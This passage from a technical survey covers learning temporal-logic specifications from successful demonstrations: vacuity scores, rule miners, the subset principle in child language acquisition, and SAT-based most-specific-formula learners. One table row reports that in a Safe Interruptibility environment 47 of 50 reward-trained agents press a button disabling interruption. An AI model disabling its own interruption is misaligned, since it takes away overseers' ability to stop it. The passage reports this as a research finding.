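where π is the policy, φ the formula, ψ the part under test and τ a run of the policy. I is 1 if the run satisfies φ but violates the strengthened version, and 0 otherwise. The score is therefore the share of successful runs in which ψ made no difference. A policy that visited "act" and then "reset" in three out of ten successful runs, and avoided "act" in the rest, would score 0.7. The score is undefined for a policy that never succeeds.

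The agent may not be responsible for a high score, because the environment may offer no successful route on which the clause matters. Bacchiani therefore compares the score with the environmental floor, the lowest score that any policy can achieve while satisfying the formula with at least a given probability. The environments are small enough to compute this floor exactly, for instance by solving a series of linear programs. In FrozenLake the floor for "reset" is zero, since the path through both cells is available.

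Bacchiani trained agents with three rewards, using 50 training runs for each: the ordinary task reward, which ignores the formula; sparse acceptance; and a shaped reward, which adds a bonus that depends on how close the run is to satisfying the formula. Bacchiani then compared the agents with other trained policies of similar success, meaning within 0.02 in the probability of satisfying the formula and within 5% of the range of task rewards. Under sparse acceptance, the vacuity score of the reset clause was on average 0.237 higher than that of comparable policies (95% interval 0.145 to 0.325), and it was higher in 44 of the 50 runs. Under the shaped reward, it was 0.165 lower (interval −0.270 to −0.060). Under the task reward, the difference of −0.073 was compatible with zero. Sparse acceptance, the reward designed most directly around the formula, therefore produced the agents that most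 often avoided the clause. The pattern held when Bacchiani changed the size of the rewards, the learning settings and the learning algorithm, but it appeared only in the FrozenLake environment.

The other environments gave different results, which Bacchiani sorts into six regimes.

| Regime | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Matched excess | Equally successful policies differ in how often the clause matters | The reset clause in FrozenLake |
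| Invariance | The clause plays the same role whatever the reward | In Taxi, every agent avoids the maintenance warning, so the duty to return for maintenance never arises |
| Attenuation | The clause's role varies, but the type of reward does not explain why | In OfficeWorld, agents fetch coffee and mail in either order, and each order goes unused in about half the cases |
| Reward/satisfaction trade-off | The task reward and the formula favour different policies | In Safe Interruptibility, 47 of 50 agents trained on the task reward press a button that disables interruption, and none trained on the formula do |
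| Learnability or stability split | Some rewards fail to produce a successful policy, or need much more training | On one grid, the shaped reward succeeds in 28 of 28 runs and the other two in none |
| Specification-ablation hazard | Altering the clause and retraining would not be a valid experiment | Most clauses in published specifications |

The findings labeled as invariance are not equally strong. In the water-tank environment, where the switching clauses always matter, the controller's dynamics force the result. In Taxi, all the trained agents behaved alike across five runs per reward, which doesn't rule out other successful routes.

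For a clause with excess vacuity, Bacchiani recommends adding scenarios that force the triggering condition, because nobody has yet seen how the agent behaves when the clause applies.

### Why weakening a clause and retraining may show nothing

Whether a clause influenced training is a separate question from whether it affected the final runs. Bacchiani proves that weakening a clause, retraining the agent and comparing the two policies can fail to detect the formula's influence on training.

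A policy that satisfies a formula with probability 1 also satisfies any less specific formula with probability 1, so it earns the maximum under sparse acceptance for either one. It also earns the maximum under the shaped reward, which adds a bonus at each step equal to the change in a potential. Over a run, these bonuses sum to the final potential minus the initial one. The initial potential does not depend on the policy, and the final potential takes one value for success and a lower value for failure. The expected total is therefore c + k·P, where P is the probability of satisfying the formula and k is positive, so the same policies are optimal under both rewards.

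If moves never failed, the theorem would apply to the four-step robot. Driving around the hazard would be optimal under both F g ∧ G ¬h and F g, so a robot trained on F g might avoid the hazard by luck, and comparing the two trained robots might show no harm from the weaker formula. If moves fail one time in ten, no policy satisfies the intended task with certainty, so the theorem doesn't apply, and the two rewards favour different routes.

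Some weakened formulas are unsuitable for testing because weakening a part turns the whole formula into a constant, or yields the same formula as weakening some other part, so that nobody could tell which part was responsible. Bacchiani screened 173 published specifications for these problems (149 from DeepLTL and 24 from Reward Machines), which contain 4,526 occurrences of parts that one might test. Of these, 3,482 coincided with another alteration and 1,297 were root-necessary, a class that Bacchiani treats as a sanity check and not as evidence. The two groups overlap, and 631 occurrences (14%) passed the screen. Bacchiani trained no agents on these specifications, so the audit measures how often the standard experiment would be invalid, not how often published formulas are vacuous.

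A corrected experiment in FrozenLake used two objectives, neither of which implied the other. One required the agent to visit the "act" cell and the other forbade it. Both were fully achievable, with the same task reward. In all 50 runs for each objective, sparse acceptance produced a policy that met its objective. The squared maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of the distance between distributions, was 0.618 between the two patterns of cells visited, against a threshold of 0.026 for differences due to chance (p = 0.0005). The method can therefore detect influence when there is some, but opposite objectives are an easy case, and the experiment gives little evidence of how much a typical clause, such as the reset rule, shapes training.

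### How miners filter vacuous rules

Programs that extract rules from logs of ordinary, mostly successful runs generate many vacuous rules, and their developers have built filters to remove them. Process mining infers the rules of a business process from its event log, which records the steps taken in each case. Many process miners use Declare, a language of rule templates that researchers usually define in temporal logic. For instance, the template Response(a, b) is G(a → F b).

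Each Declare rule has an activation, the event that triggers it, and a target, the behaviour the rule then requires. *Mining Constraints from Reference Process Models for Detecting Best-Practice Violations* (2024) gives the example of Precedence(a, b), which requires a to have occurred before any b. Its activation is b, so a trace without b satisfies it vacuously. *Discriminative Rule Learning for Outcome-Guided Process Model Discovery* (2025) classifies each trace as satisfying, violating or vacuously satisfying each rule.

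Miners turn this distinction into scores. In one common definition, the support of a rule is the number of activations that meet the target, divided by the number of all activations. Confidence is the support multiplied by the share of traces with at least one activation. In an example from *Comprehensive Process Drift Detection with Visual Analytics* (2019), Response(a, b) has a support of 0.8, but a is missing from one of seven traces, so its confidence is 0.8 × 6/7 ≈ 0.69. *SQL Queries for Declarative Process Mining on Event Logs of Relational Databases* (2015) notes that two definitions of these scores are in use. *Conformance Checking Based on Multi-Perspective Declarative Process Models* (2015) describes fulfilment and violation scores that are both zero for a rule with no activations, so any positive threshold for fulfilment removes the rule.

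Texada mines LTL formulas by filling any template the user supplies with events from a log. By default, it reports each result that holds on every trace (Lemieux and Beschastnikh, *Investigating Program Behavior Using the Texada LTL Specifications Miner*). To score a rule G(φ), *General LTL Specification Mining*, by Lemieux, Park and Beschastnikh, counts only the steps at which the rule could have failed. The number of these steps is the rule's support potential, the number at which the rule also holds is its support, and confidence is support divided by support potential. For the rule "p is always followed by q", the trace pppq has a support of 3 out of 3, pqpp has 1 out of 3, and rrrr has 0 out of 0. Texada's designers first considered counting every step at which φ holds, but rrrr would then score four out of four, the same as pppq, though it contains neither p nor q.

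When a rule's confidence is 0 out of 0, Texada sets it to 1, whereas the Declare scores set it to 0. Texada's default thresholds require a confidence of 1 and a support of at least 0, so it reports vacuous rules. A separate option removes them by raising the required support to 1.

These filters would remove G(h → F g) for the four-step robot, but a miner still could not propose G ¬h unless someone supplied the label h. Texada fills templates with events that occur in the log, Declare miners do the same with activities, and h never occurs in a successful demonstration.

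### Weak formulas that pass every check

Even if the learner knows about h, F g still passes every test above, because some trace violates it, it has no redundant part, and replacing g with "false" gives a formula that no demonstration satisfies. G ¬h, the intended task F g ∧ G ¬h, and even the over-strict formula that limits the robot to one step at the goal also pass these tests, so vacuity checks don't help the learner choose among the four.

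A vacuity check cannot detect that F g leaves out G ¬h, because it compares a formula only with the stronger formulas obtained by replacing one of its parts. F g has no part that mentions the hazard, so no replacement can produce G ¬h. Ball and Kupferman make the same point about specifications written by hand. Even after a system passes both the proof and the vacuity check, the specification may not cover all the behaviour that matters. They write that completeness depends entirely on the competence of the specification's author, and that behaviour the specification omits has probably escaped the designer's attention too.

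A vacuity filter can also discard a correct rule. If the teacher requires a reset after the action but never performs the action in the demonstrations, the filter removes G(act → F reset). Replacing the rule with its strengthened version, G ¬act, would forbid an action that the teacher allows.

Model checkers also use a kind of test called coverage, which changes the system and leaves the formula alone. In the version Ball and Kupferman describe, a state is covered if changing a variable's value there makes the specification fail. For the demonstration gnnn, the test might change the second label to h. The result, ghnn, still satisfies F g, which correctly suggests that a rule about hazards is missing. But changing the same label to g gives ggnn, which also satisfies F g. In this case no rule is missing, because the teacher doesn't mind if the robot stays at the goal. The learner can't tell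 the two cases apart without knowing that ghnn is a failure, and it has seen only successes.

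## What is the subset principle, and how has it fared in the study of language acquisition?

Children learning to talk are in nearly the same position as a program that learns from demonstrations. They hear sentences of their language and have to work out a grammar that also covers sentences they haven't heard. As with formulas, further examples can correct a grammar that is too narrow but not one that is merely too broad. The subset principle is therefore that when two grammars fit everything the child has heard, and one generates only some of the other's sentences, the child should not choose the broader one.

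### Do parents correct their children?

The principle would be unnecessary if parents reliably told children which sentences are ungrammatical. Linguists call this negative evidence, and children sometimes receive it without benefiting. MacWhinney (2004), in *A multiple process solution to the logical problem of language acquisition*, repeats an exchange that the psychologist David McNeill published in 1966. A child said "Nobody don't like me", and the mother told the child to say "Nobody likes me". After eight rounds, the child said "Nobody don't likes me".

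Most corrections are less direct. When another child said "I feeled it", the adult replied "You felt it", and the child then said "I felt it". Matthew Saxton argues that children who hear the two forms side by side can recognize the adult's form as the right one. Gary Marcus argued in 1993 that such replies are too inconsistent for children to rely on, since parents also rephrase sentences that contain no mistake. He calculated that a child would have to repeat an ungrammatical sentence about 85 times to learn from the pattern of replies that it was wrong. Researchers also found that a boy who could not speak, and so made no errors for anyone to correct, learned grammatical rules anyway. Corrections may speed up learning, but children probably don't depend on them.

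People on both sides of the debate over innate grammar accept this premise. In *Clarifying the logical problem of language acquisition*, a reply to MacWhinney, Pinker (2004) points out that Martin Braine, the psychologist who first noticed the lack of negative evidence, firmly opposed the idea of innate grammar.

The sentences children hear are mostly correct. Noam Chomsky had described them as full of errors and false starts, but MacWhinney cites a 1977 study that found mothers' speech to children almost always well formed. In later work, MacWhinney and colleagues found that software could parse adults' speech to children about as accurately as text from the *Wall Street Journal*.

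### From Baker to Berwick

Some researchers call the problem Baker's paradox, after the linguist C. L. Baker, who made it concrete in a 1979 paper. English speakers say both "give the book to the library" and "give the library the book". They say "recommend the book to the library" but reject "recommend the library the book". A child who has heard several verbs in both patterns might conclude that all such verbs allow both, and no sentence the child heard would contradict this. Baker proposed that children record the patterns they have heard with each verb instead of forming a general rule.

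François Dell found a similar problem in French pronunciation in 1981. In casual speech, French speakers may drop the final l of *table* or the final r of *arbre*. They do this only after consonants such as b and t, so the l of *parle* stays. A learner could adopt this rule or a shorter one that lets speakers drop any final l or r. Because dropping is optional, hearing *parle* with its l does not contradict the shorter rule. Linguists at the time generally assumed that children prefer the shortest grammar that fits, but Dell concluded that for optional rules they must prefer the grammar that generates less. A learner faces the same choice between F g and F g ∧ G ¬h for the four-step robot. Phonologists still argue this way. Rasin and Katzir, for example, follow Dell and others in adopting one account of learning and working out what it implies about grammar.

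Robert Berwick, who wrote a program that learned rules of English syntax from grammatical sentences alone, gave the principle its name and made the largest claims for it. Lust (1986), in *Remarks on the Psychological Reality of the Subset Principle*, quotes Berwick as saying that the principle accounts for every constraint linguists had proposed on the order in which children acquire a language. Under the principle, a child begins with the narrowest option and moves to a broader one only when a sentence requires it. The principle would also settle which options are "unmarked", or defaults, which linguists could previously identify only by relying on a particular theory of grammar.

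Berwick also called the principle a necessary condition for learning from positive examples. This is too strong as a general mathematical claim, because some classes of languages can be learned only by a learner that sometimes guesses too broadly and then narrows its guess. Lust's formal statement of the principle is Angluin's tell-tale condition, which is a property of a class of languages, whereas the subset principle is a rule that an individual learner may or may not follow.

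### "Never too broad" and "the smallest"

Researchers state the subset principle in two ways that are easy to confuse. In the weaker version, a learner must not guess a language if a more specific candidate fits the same data. In the stronger version, the learner must guess the smallest language that fits. Rita Manzini and Kenneth Wexler's 1987 formulation, the best known, is the stronger one.

The versions agree when the candidate languages are nested, so that one of any two contains the other. Manzini and Wexler call this assumption the Subset Condition. Without it, there may be no smallest language. Suppose the four-step robot's learner has only the candidates F g and G ¬h and has seen gnnn. Both formulas fit, and neither language contains the other. The weaker version allows either guess, but if "smallest" means "contained in all the others", neither formula qualifies. Counting traces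 would favour G ¬h, which allows 16 traces, over F g, which allows 65, but this works only because every run has the same length. If runs could have any length, both languages would be infinite.

Both versions compare only the candidates available to the learner, so neither by itself requires the learner to memorize what it has seen. In most theories of language acquisition, the candidates are possible human grammars, and even the narrowest generates infinitely many sentences, so a child who follows the principle still generalizes a great deal. A specification learner's candidates can include a formula satisfied only by the demonstrations the learner has seen, and a learner that follows the principle will then choose that formula.

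### A worked case: "himself" and "him"

Manzini and Wexler applied the principle to the rules for interpreting reflexives such as "himself" and pronouns such as "him". They worked within a theory in which children are born with a set of parameters, or points on which languages differ, and learn a grammar largely by choosing a value for each parameter from a short list.

The parameter here is the size of the binding domain, a region of the sentence. A reflexive must refer to someone mentioned inside its domain, and a pronoun must not. Manzini and Wexler allow five sizes. The table shows how the narrowest and widest affect two of Lust's examples, "John wants Tom to make Sam adore himself" and the same sentence with "him" in place of "himself".

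| Word | Domain is the smallest clause | Domain is the whole sentence |
|---|---|---|
| himself | Sam | Sam, Tom or John |
| him | Tom, John or someone not mentioned | someone not mentioned |

Each language is now a set of sentences paired with their meanings. For "himself", the narrow domain gives the more specific language. English uses the narrow domain, so an English-speaking child who starts there never has to change. A child learning Japanese also starts with the narrow domain, but abandons it on hearing a sentence in which the reflexive *zibun* refers to a more distant subject. If the English-speaking child started with the wide domain, no correct sentence could reveal the mistake.

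For "him", the order is reversed, because a wider domain rules out more meanings. The child must start with the wide domain and narrow it only after hearing a sentence such as "John wants Tom to admire him", where "him" clearly means John. One setting for the whole language would not work, so Manzini and Wexler attach the parameter to individual words.

Experiments have produced evidence against the second prediction. Chien and Wexler, among others, found that English-speaking children as old as five often accept "John admires him" as meaning that John admires himself. A child who started with the most restrictive setting should reject this reading. Chien and Wexler propose that the children know the grammatical rule but have not yet learned when speakers may use two expressions for the same person. They report in support that the children do much better with sentences such as "every bear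 is touching her", where "every bear" does not name one individual. MacWhinney suggests instead that children may learn the binding rules from the sentences they hear.

Lust discusses two further predictions that failed. Berwick suggested that children might first treat an unfamiliar pronoun or reflexive as a reflexive, because pronouns can appear in more structures. He added that the subset principle does not require this, since pronouns and reflexives appear in almost complementary positions and neither set of structures contains the other. Children's first interpretations turned out to depend on the context. The other prediction was that children would first treat links between words as obligatory, because an optional rule allows more. Lust and colleagues found that young children often treated as optional a link that adult English requires. In 1993, Kapur, Lust and colleagues returned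 to binding domains and argued against using the principle to explain how children learn them.

### Is one language really contained in the other?

The null subject parameter, which determines whether speakers may leave out the subject of a sentence, seems an even simpler case. Italian allows sentences with and without a subject, whereas English normally requires one. If English were the more specific language, the subset principle would predict that children start by requiring subjects. But young English-speaking children leave them out, saying things like "want more".

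It is doubtful that either English or Italian contains the other. English requires a dummy subject in "it is raining", and Italian has no equivalent word, so each language has a type of sentence that the other lacks, and the principle gives no guidance about which to try first. MacLaughlin, in *Language acquisition and the Subset Principle*, criticizes this parameter and several others that linguists had offered as examples, but still holds that the principle operates when children learn their first language, though not when people learn a second.

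Lust defends the principle by arguing that it should compare grammars, not sets of sentences. English has verbs that can appear alone, as in "he ate", or with an object, as in "he ate a meal". If children compare sets of sentences, they should begin with bare verbs only, since this gives the smaller set. But on some theories a bare verb results from an extra rule that deletes the object. Children should then begin with the more restrictive grammar, which lacks this rule and in which verbs have their objects. Lust finds that the grammar-based predictions fit the data on children better. However, these predictions depend on a particular linguistic theory, and Lust accepts that no one can define the principle without one. A failed prediction may therefore count against the theory rather than the principle.

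A specification learner does not have this choice, because a monitor or a reward depends only on which traces satisfy the formula. Two formulas that look quite different may accept the same traces, and then neither is safer than the other.

Mark Hale and Charles Reiss raised a related objection in a 2003 paper on the subset principle in phonology. Many accounts assume that infants begin with few distinctions between sounds and add more as they need them. Hale and Reiss argue that a learner who follows the principle must do the reverse. An infant who cannot distinguish the vowels of "beat" and "bit" has to state every rule about one of them as a rule about both, and so starts with a hypothesis that is too broad. To start with the narrowest hypothesis, the infant must have all the distinctions from the beginning and ignore those that turn out not to matter. This criticism does not refute the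 principle, but it shows how much the principle depends on the learner's vocabulary. The same is true of the four-step robot's learner, which could not state G ¬h without the label h.

### A learner that forgets its examples

In *The Subset Principle in Syntax* (2005), Janet Dean Fodor and William Sakas asked what a child would need in order to obey the principle. They assumed that the child hears only grammatical sentences, chooses from a finite set of grammars given in advance, and learns incrementally, remembering only its current grammar and the sentence it is hearing.

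A child cannot avoid choosing a superset without knowing which languages contain which others. It might compare the languages directly, but they are infinite, and for the context-free grammars that linguists often use to describe phrase structure, no algorithm can decide in general whether one grammar generates everything another does. The child might instead be born with a complete list of the containments, but this would require a very large amount of innate knowledge. Or it might infer the containments from the grammars, for example if each parameter had a default value that always gave the smaller language. This would require less innate knowledge, but it fails if the effect of one parameter depends on the settings of others.

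Even a child who knew which languages contain which would have trouble, because it forgets earlier input. Suppose the robot's learner chooses among three formulas, G ¬h, F g and "true", and keeps only its current formula and the newest demonstration. The table shows two histories for this learner.

| Demonstrations | Guess after the first | Formulas that fit both | Correct guess after both |
|---|---|---|---|
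| gnnn, then hgnn | G ¬h | F g and "true" | F g |
| nnnn, then hgnn | G ¬h | "true" | "true" |

The learner may guess G ¬h whether the first demonstration is gnnn or nnnn. The next demonstration, hgnn, rules out that guess. In both histories the learner now has only its old guess, G ¬h, and the example hgnn to work from, so it must make the same new guess. If it guesses "true", it breaks the subset principle in the history that began with gnnn, and no later success can correct it. To be safe, it must guess F g, the most specific formula that allows hgnn. In the history that began with nnnn, this means rejecting a run that the teacher has already shown to be acceptable.

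Fodor and Sakas call this loss retrenchment. Here the learner could escape it by seeing hnnn, which only "true" allows. To escape it, a child would need a single sentence that showed everything it had learned so far, and a short sentence shows very little. A child who followed the principle strictly would therefore keep dropping constructions it had already learned, and children do not seem to do this nearly as much as the principle would require.

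The problem disappears if the learner remembers either its examples or the candidates it has ruled out. In the history that began with nnnn, that first run eliminated F g, so a learner that remembers this knows after hgnn that only "true" is left. Either kind of memory is demanding for a child, who would have to remember thousands of sentences or a long list of rejected grammars.

A program can easily store all its demonstrations and check every new candidate against them. Determining which languages contain which is harder, although it is easier than for grammars. A formula φ is more specific than ψ if no trace satisfies φ ∧ ¬ψ and some trace satisfies ψ ∧ ¬φ. A program can check both conditions with the search that detects trivially true formulas, which always gives an answer but may take exponential time. Listing all the containments in advance is impractical, since the 94 million formulas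 of at most nine nodes form more than four quadrillion pairs. Comparing the form of two formulas works in simple cases, because adding a condition with ∧ never enlarges a language. But it misses less obvious relations, such as the equivalence between n U (g ∧ ¬X F ¬n) and the 14-node formula that allows the robot only one step at the goal.

### Children who overgeneralize and recover

Children do guess too broadly, which they would not do if they always obeyed the principle. English-speaking children say "goed" and "Don't giggle me". Pinker cites "Button me the rest". MacWhinney reports that one boy, aged three to four, asked questions such as "What am I cooking on a hot?", in which "what" had replaced "stove". Adults don't talk like this, so children must have some way to correct a grammar that is too broad.

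A defender of the principle can answer that "goed" is a slip, made when a child whose grammar contains only "went" fails to remember it in time and falls back on the regular ending. This explanation suits irregular verbs but is harder to apply to "Don't giggle me", where the child has no correct form like "went" to forget.

MacWhinney proposes instead that several mechanisms work together, some of which prevent overgeneralization and some of which repair it. The main repair mechanism is competition. A child produces "goed" by analogy with other verbs, but each "went" the child hears strengthens the memory of the correct form, until "went" wins every time. Children can also monitor their own speech, as when one says "I gived, uh, gave my friend a peach". In some cases they need to learn a new distinction. English speakers say "I shook my shoes loose" but not "I untied my shoes loose", and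 a child may have to notice a difference in meaning between the two kinds of verb to stop making the error.

Pinker objects that competition would rule out too many sentences. If hearing "deliver the package" led learners to reject "deliver him a package", hearing "fax the instructions" should lead them to reject "fax him the instructions", which English speakers accept. Many verbs appear in several patterns without any sign that the patterns compete.

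Competition would not help a specification learner much. It depends on the assumption that a meaning usually has one form, so evidence for "went" is also evidence against "goed". But a task usually has many acceptable runs, and a learner that treated gnnn as evidence against every other way of reaching the goal would end up memorizing the demonstrations.

MacWhinney also argues that children can be cautious without comparing languages. They first learn patterns for single words, such as who gives what to whom with "give", and extend them only to words with similar meanings. This is close to Baker's solution, and it avoids the question of containment because a pattern that covers only what the child has heard is already narrow. Pinker replies that a truly cautious child would only repeat sentences, whereas children readily produce "wugged" from the made-up verb "wug". Children generalize along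 some dimensions and hold back along others, so a theory has to specify which. A program that starts from its demonstrations and relaxes them also needs this specification, because relaxing the order of events, their timing or the labels leads to different formulas.

### Can silence count as evidence?

A child may also learn from what it does not hear, which linguists call indirect negative evidence. MacWhinney describes the calculation for "goed". If one in five uses of an ordinary verb is a past tense ending in "-ed", a child who has heard forms of "go" a thousand times should have heard "goed" about two hundred times. Having never heard it, the child can conclude that it is ungrammatical.

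Pinker objects that children never hear "wugged", just as they never hear "goed", yet they produce it without hesitation. MacWhinney's calculation can handle this example, because a child who has just met the verb "wug" would expect to have heard "wugged" rarely if at all, so its absence means almost nothing. Pinker's more serious criticism is that the child must already have decided which categories to count, and MacWhinney does not say what they are. This matters because almost every possible sentence of more than a few words is also missing from what the child hears.

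Treating absence as evidence can also mislead a learner. Charles Yang notes that English-speaking children rarely hear dummy subjects, such as "there" in "there is rain". A child who took their rarity as evidence would conclude for a while that English is like Chinese, in which speakers can omit a subject that is already the topic of conversation. He adds that English-speaking children do omit subjects in much the way Chinese adults do.

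Pinker's general objection is that the mechanisms on MacWhinney's list are not alternatives to innate constraints. Any learner that generalizes from a finite sample must favour some generalizations over others before it sees the data, and each mechanism is a proposal about those preferences. *The Multiple Processes Approach*, MacWhinney's reply to twelve commentaries, reports that most of them supported a combination of mechanisms but disagreed about what each mechanism contributes. Hoff, in *Progress, but not a full solution to the logical problem*, was among those who thought the combination left part of the problem unsolved.

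### Does statistical learning replace the principle?

Pearl argues in *How statistical learning can play well with Universal Grammar* that children do not need the subset principle as a separate rule, because a preference for the narrower grammar follows from Bayesian inference. A Bayesian learner compares hypotheses by multiplying the prior probability of each by the probability of the data under it. In Pearl's example, a narrow grammar can generate 10 sentences, and a broad one can generate the same 10 and 10 more. Both have a prior of one half. If each grammar generates all its sentences with equal probability, any sentence they share has a probability of 1/10 under the narrow grammar and 1/20 under the broad one. After one such sentence, the narrow grammar is twice as probable as the broad one, and after five it is 2⁵ = 32 times as probable. Cognitive scientists call this effect the size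 principle.

A learner following the subset principle rejects the broad grammar at once, whatever it believed beforehand. A Bayesian learner's preference for the narrow grammar grows with the evidence, and a strong prior for the broad one can delay it. If the Bayesian learner initially considered the broad grammar 100 times as probable, perhaps because it was simpler, it would still prefer that grammar after five sentences and switch after seven. It would have guessed too broadly and retreated without hearing a sentence that contradicted its guess. Children do the same when they stop saying "goed", which the subset principle alone does not explain.

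Pearl cites experiments suggesting that infants as young as six months can make this kind of inference. The calculation assumes that speakers draw sentences at random from their whole language, but speech to small children is not a random sample of English.

Other kinds of statistical learning do not favour the narrower grammar. In Yang's variational learning, a reinforcement-based theory that Pearl discusses, the child keeps a probability for each grammar and picks one at random, according to these probabilities, to analyse each sentence. The chosen grammar's probability rises if it succeeds and falls if it fails. When the child's language is the narrow one, both grammars succeed on every sentence, so the chosen grammar always becomes more probable. Each grammar's expected probability therefore never changes, but the actual probabilities drift until one grammar's is close to 1. If the two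 start out equal, the child ends up with the broad grammar half the time. Such a learner would need the subset principle or something like it.

Under Yang's Tolerance Principle, a child decides whether to generalize by counting words instead of comparing languages. The child should adopt a general rule despite exceptions if doing so would make it faster to retrieve words from memory. A rule that could apply to N words can have at most N/ln N exceptions, which is 21 for 100 words. According to Pearl, the main evidence that children use this threshold comes from a single study of five- to eight-year-olds learning an artificial language.

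Pearl argues that whichever method children use, it can only choose among hypotheses they are already able to form. This limit applies even if statistics replace a rule for moving through the hypotheses. The Bayesian learner in the example arrives at the narrow grammar because that grammar was one of its two options. If the four-step robot's learner could choose only between F g and "true", it would choose F g with high confidence by the same calculation, and the robot could still drive through the hazard.

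## How does a learner find the most specific formula of bounded size?

A program that follows the subset principle has too many candidate formulas to compare every pair. Practical learners instead start with one formula that fits the demonstrations and repeatedly replace it with a more specific one that also fits, stopping when there is none.

### The bounded problem

Roy and colleagues define the task as follows. Given a set of demonstrations and a size bound n, the learner must find a formula φ such that:

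- every demonstration satisfies φ;
- the size of φ is at most n;
- no formula that meets the first two conditions is more specific than φ.

They measure size by counting distinct subformulas, whereas the sizes given for the four-step robot count nodes in the syntax tree.

The learner must look for the most specific formula because otherwise "true" would be a valid answer. It needs a size bound because without one the answer is always the formula that accepts only the demonstrations, since any consistent formula must accept at least those. The bound also keeps the answer readable and leaves finitely many candidates, which is why a learner can identify the target.

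The idea of combining a size limit with a preference for the most specific hypothesis comes from work on automata. In *Inferring DFA without Negative Examples*, Avellaneda and Petrenko (2019) proposed choosing a deterministic finite automaton (DFA) whose language is as small as possible, subject to a limit on its number of states. In a DFA, the current state and the next label always determine the next state. They describe the limit as setting the degree of approximation, since an automaton with few states has to generalize and one with many can reproduce the examples.

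Few learners address this problem. Neider and Roy compare twelve lines of work on learning LTL formulas, of which only two use successes alone and only one, Roy and colleagues' method, guarantees a most specific formula. Recent learners still tend to require failures, including those in *LTLf Learning Meets Boolean Set Cover* and in Ho, Krishna and Madnani's *On Synthesis of Metric Interval Temporal Logics* (2026), which learns formulas with time limits.

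### Several answers to one problem

There may be more than one most specific formula, so the definition refers to "a" most specific formula. With a bound of two nodes, the robot's demonstrations gnnn, ngnn and nnng have three: ¬h, F g and F n. None of these implies another, because the run hgnn satisfies F g and F n but not ¬h, nnnn satisfies ¬h and F n but not F g, and gggg satisfies ¬h and F g but not F n. If runs could have any length, X true would be a fourth, since it requires only that the run have at least two steps.

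A bound of three nodes replaces these with four stricter formulas, again incomparable.

| Formula | What it demands | Four-step traces it admits | A failure it admits |
|---|---|---|---|
| G ¬h | never enter a hazard | 16 | nnnn |
| X X n | the third label is n | 27 | hhnh |
| n U g | only n until the goal | 40 | nngh |
| g U n | only g until the first n | 40 | nhhh |

G ¬h and n U g each capture part of the task, while X X n and g U n describe coincidences in the demonstrations. The definition counts all four as equally good answers. Roy and colleagues look for any one of the most specific models and leave finding all of them to future work.

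With a bound of six nodes, the learner can consider both the intended task, F g ∧ G ¬h, and F g ∧ X X n, which also fits the demonstrations. If it accepts F g ∧ X X n, it can never reach the intended task, because each new guess must be more specific than the last, and the intended task allows gggg, which F g ∧ X X n rules out. With a bound of nine or more, the learner cannot return the intended task at all, because the one-visit formula n U (g ∧ ¬X F ¬n) also fits and is more specific.

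### Inventing failures

Avellaneda and Petrenko's learner reuses a method designed for data that include failures. Bordais and Neider (2025) describe the procedure in *Learning DFAs from Positive Examples Only via Word Counting*. The learner uses a SAT solver, a program that looks for true-or-false values that satisfy a list of logical constraints, to find an automaton that accepts every demonstration and rejects every run on a list of failures. The list of failures starts empty. Whenever the learner finds that a candidate is not as specific as possible, it adds a run that shows this to the list and searches again.

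Roy and colleagues built a version for temporal formulas, which keeps a current formula and compares each new guess with it.

- If the two have the same language, the learner bars the solver from proposing that guess again.
- If the guess is more specific, it becomes the current formula. The learner lists a run that satisfies the old formula but not the new one, so that the old one cannot return.
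- Otherwise, the learner lists a run that satisfies the guess but not the current formula, which eliminates the guess.

When the solver cannot find another guess, the current formula is the answer. The list never rules out a more specific formula, because every run on it violates the current formula and so violates any more specific one.

No teacher has rejected the runs on this list. If the robot's learner currently holds X X n and the solver proposes F g, the learner may list gggg as a failure, although the teacher would accept that run. The invented failures keep the search moving toward more specific formulas, and they add no information about the task beyond the demonstrations and the size bound.

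Roy and colleagues criticize the method as inefficient because the solver is given the list but not the current automaton, so many of its candidates are no more specific than the current one.

### Asking for a strictly smaller language

An alternative for automata puts the comparison between languages into the solver's constraints. The learner starts with the one-state automaton that accepts every run. It then queries the solver for an automaton with at most n states that accepts the demonstrations and has a strictly smaller language. If the solver finds one, the learner adopts it and queries again. If none exists, the current automaton is a most specific one within the size bound.

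The constraints have four parts. One part makes the solver's variables describe a valid automaton, with exactly one next state for each state and label. Another part records which state the new automaton reaches after each prefix of each demonstration, and requires it to accept each full demonstration. Demonstrations that begin alike share prefixes, so the robot's three runs have 12 different prefixes, including the empty one.

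The remaining two parts compare the new automaton with the current one. To ensure containment, the constraints track the pairs of states that the two automata can reach by reading the same run, and require the new automaton to reject wherever the current one would. There are at most n² such pairs, so the constraints can cover runs of every length without listing them. To ensure that the languages differ, the solver must also find a run that the current automaton accepts and the new one rejects. Roy and colleagues show that if such a run exists, one exists with at most n² steps, so the constraints need to describe only runs up to that length.

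With a limit of two states, the robot's learner might go through the following guesses.

| Guess | Runs the automaton accepts |
|---|---|
| 1 | all runs |
| 2 | runs that reach the goal |
| 3 | runs with a step at the goal since the last hazard |
| 4 | runs with an odd number of steps at the goal since the last hazard |

If a run has no hazard, "since the last hazard" means since the start. Each demonstration has exactly one step at the goal, so it satisfies all four conditions. No two-state automaton that accepts the demonstrations is more specific than the last guess. But the last guess accepts hgnn, which enters the hazard, and rejects ggnn, which the teacher would allow.

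The intended task needs three states, one for runs that have not yet reached the goal, one for runs that have, and one for runs that have entered a hazard. But three states also suffice for "an odd number of steps at the goal and no hazard", which is more specific and fits the same demonstrations. A learner that picks the most specific automaton within a size bound therefore cannot return the intended task from these three runs, whatever the bound. Another demonstration, such as ggnn, would refute the odd-number rule.

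### Why formulas are harder than automata

LTLf can define only some of the languages that automata can define. For example, no LTLf formula can require an odd number of steps at the goal for runs of every length. A learner therefore cannot simply find the most specific automaton and translate it into a formula, but has to search among the formulas.

The obstacle is checking containment, meaning that every run satisfying one formula also satisfies the other. A SAT solver searches for a single satisfying assignment, so it can look for a run on which two formulas differ, but containment must hold for all runs. For automata, containment can be checked with a small table of state pairs. A formula has no explicit states, though, and the number of states in the smallest equivalent automaton may be doubly exponential in the formula's size.

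Roy and colleagues therefore combine the two approaches in an algorithm they call semi-symbolic. Given the current formula φ, the solver looks for a formula φ′ that is within the size bound, fits the demonstrations, and is violated by every invented failure and by at least one run that satisfies φ. The last requirement excludes formulas with the same language as φ or a larger one, but not formulas that are incomparable with φ. The learner then checks outside the solver whether φ′ implies φ. If it does, φ′ becomes the current formula. If not, the learner converts the formulas into automata, searches them for a run that satisfies φ′ and violates φ, and adds that run to the invented failures.

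With a bound of three nodes, the robot's learner might proceed like this.

| Current formula | Solver's guess | Does the guess imply the current formula? | What the learner does |
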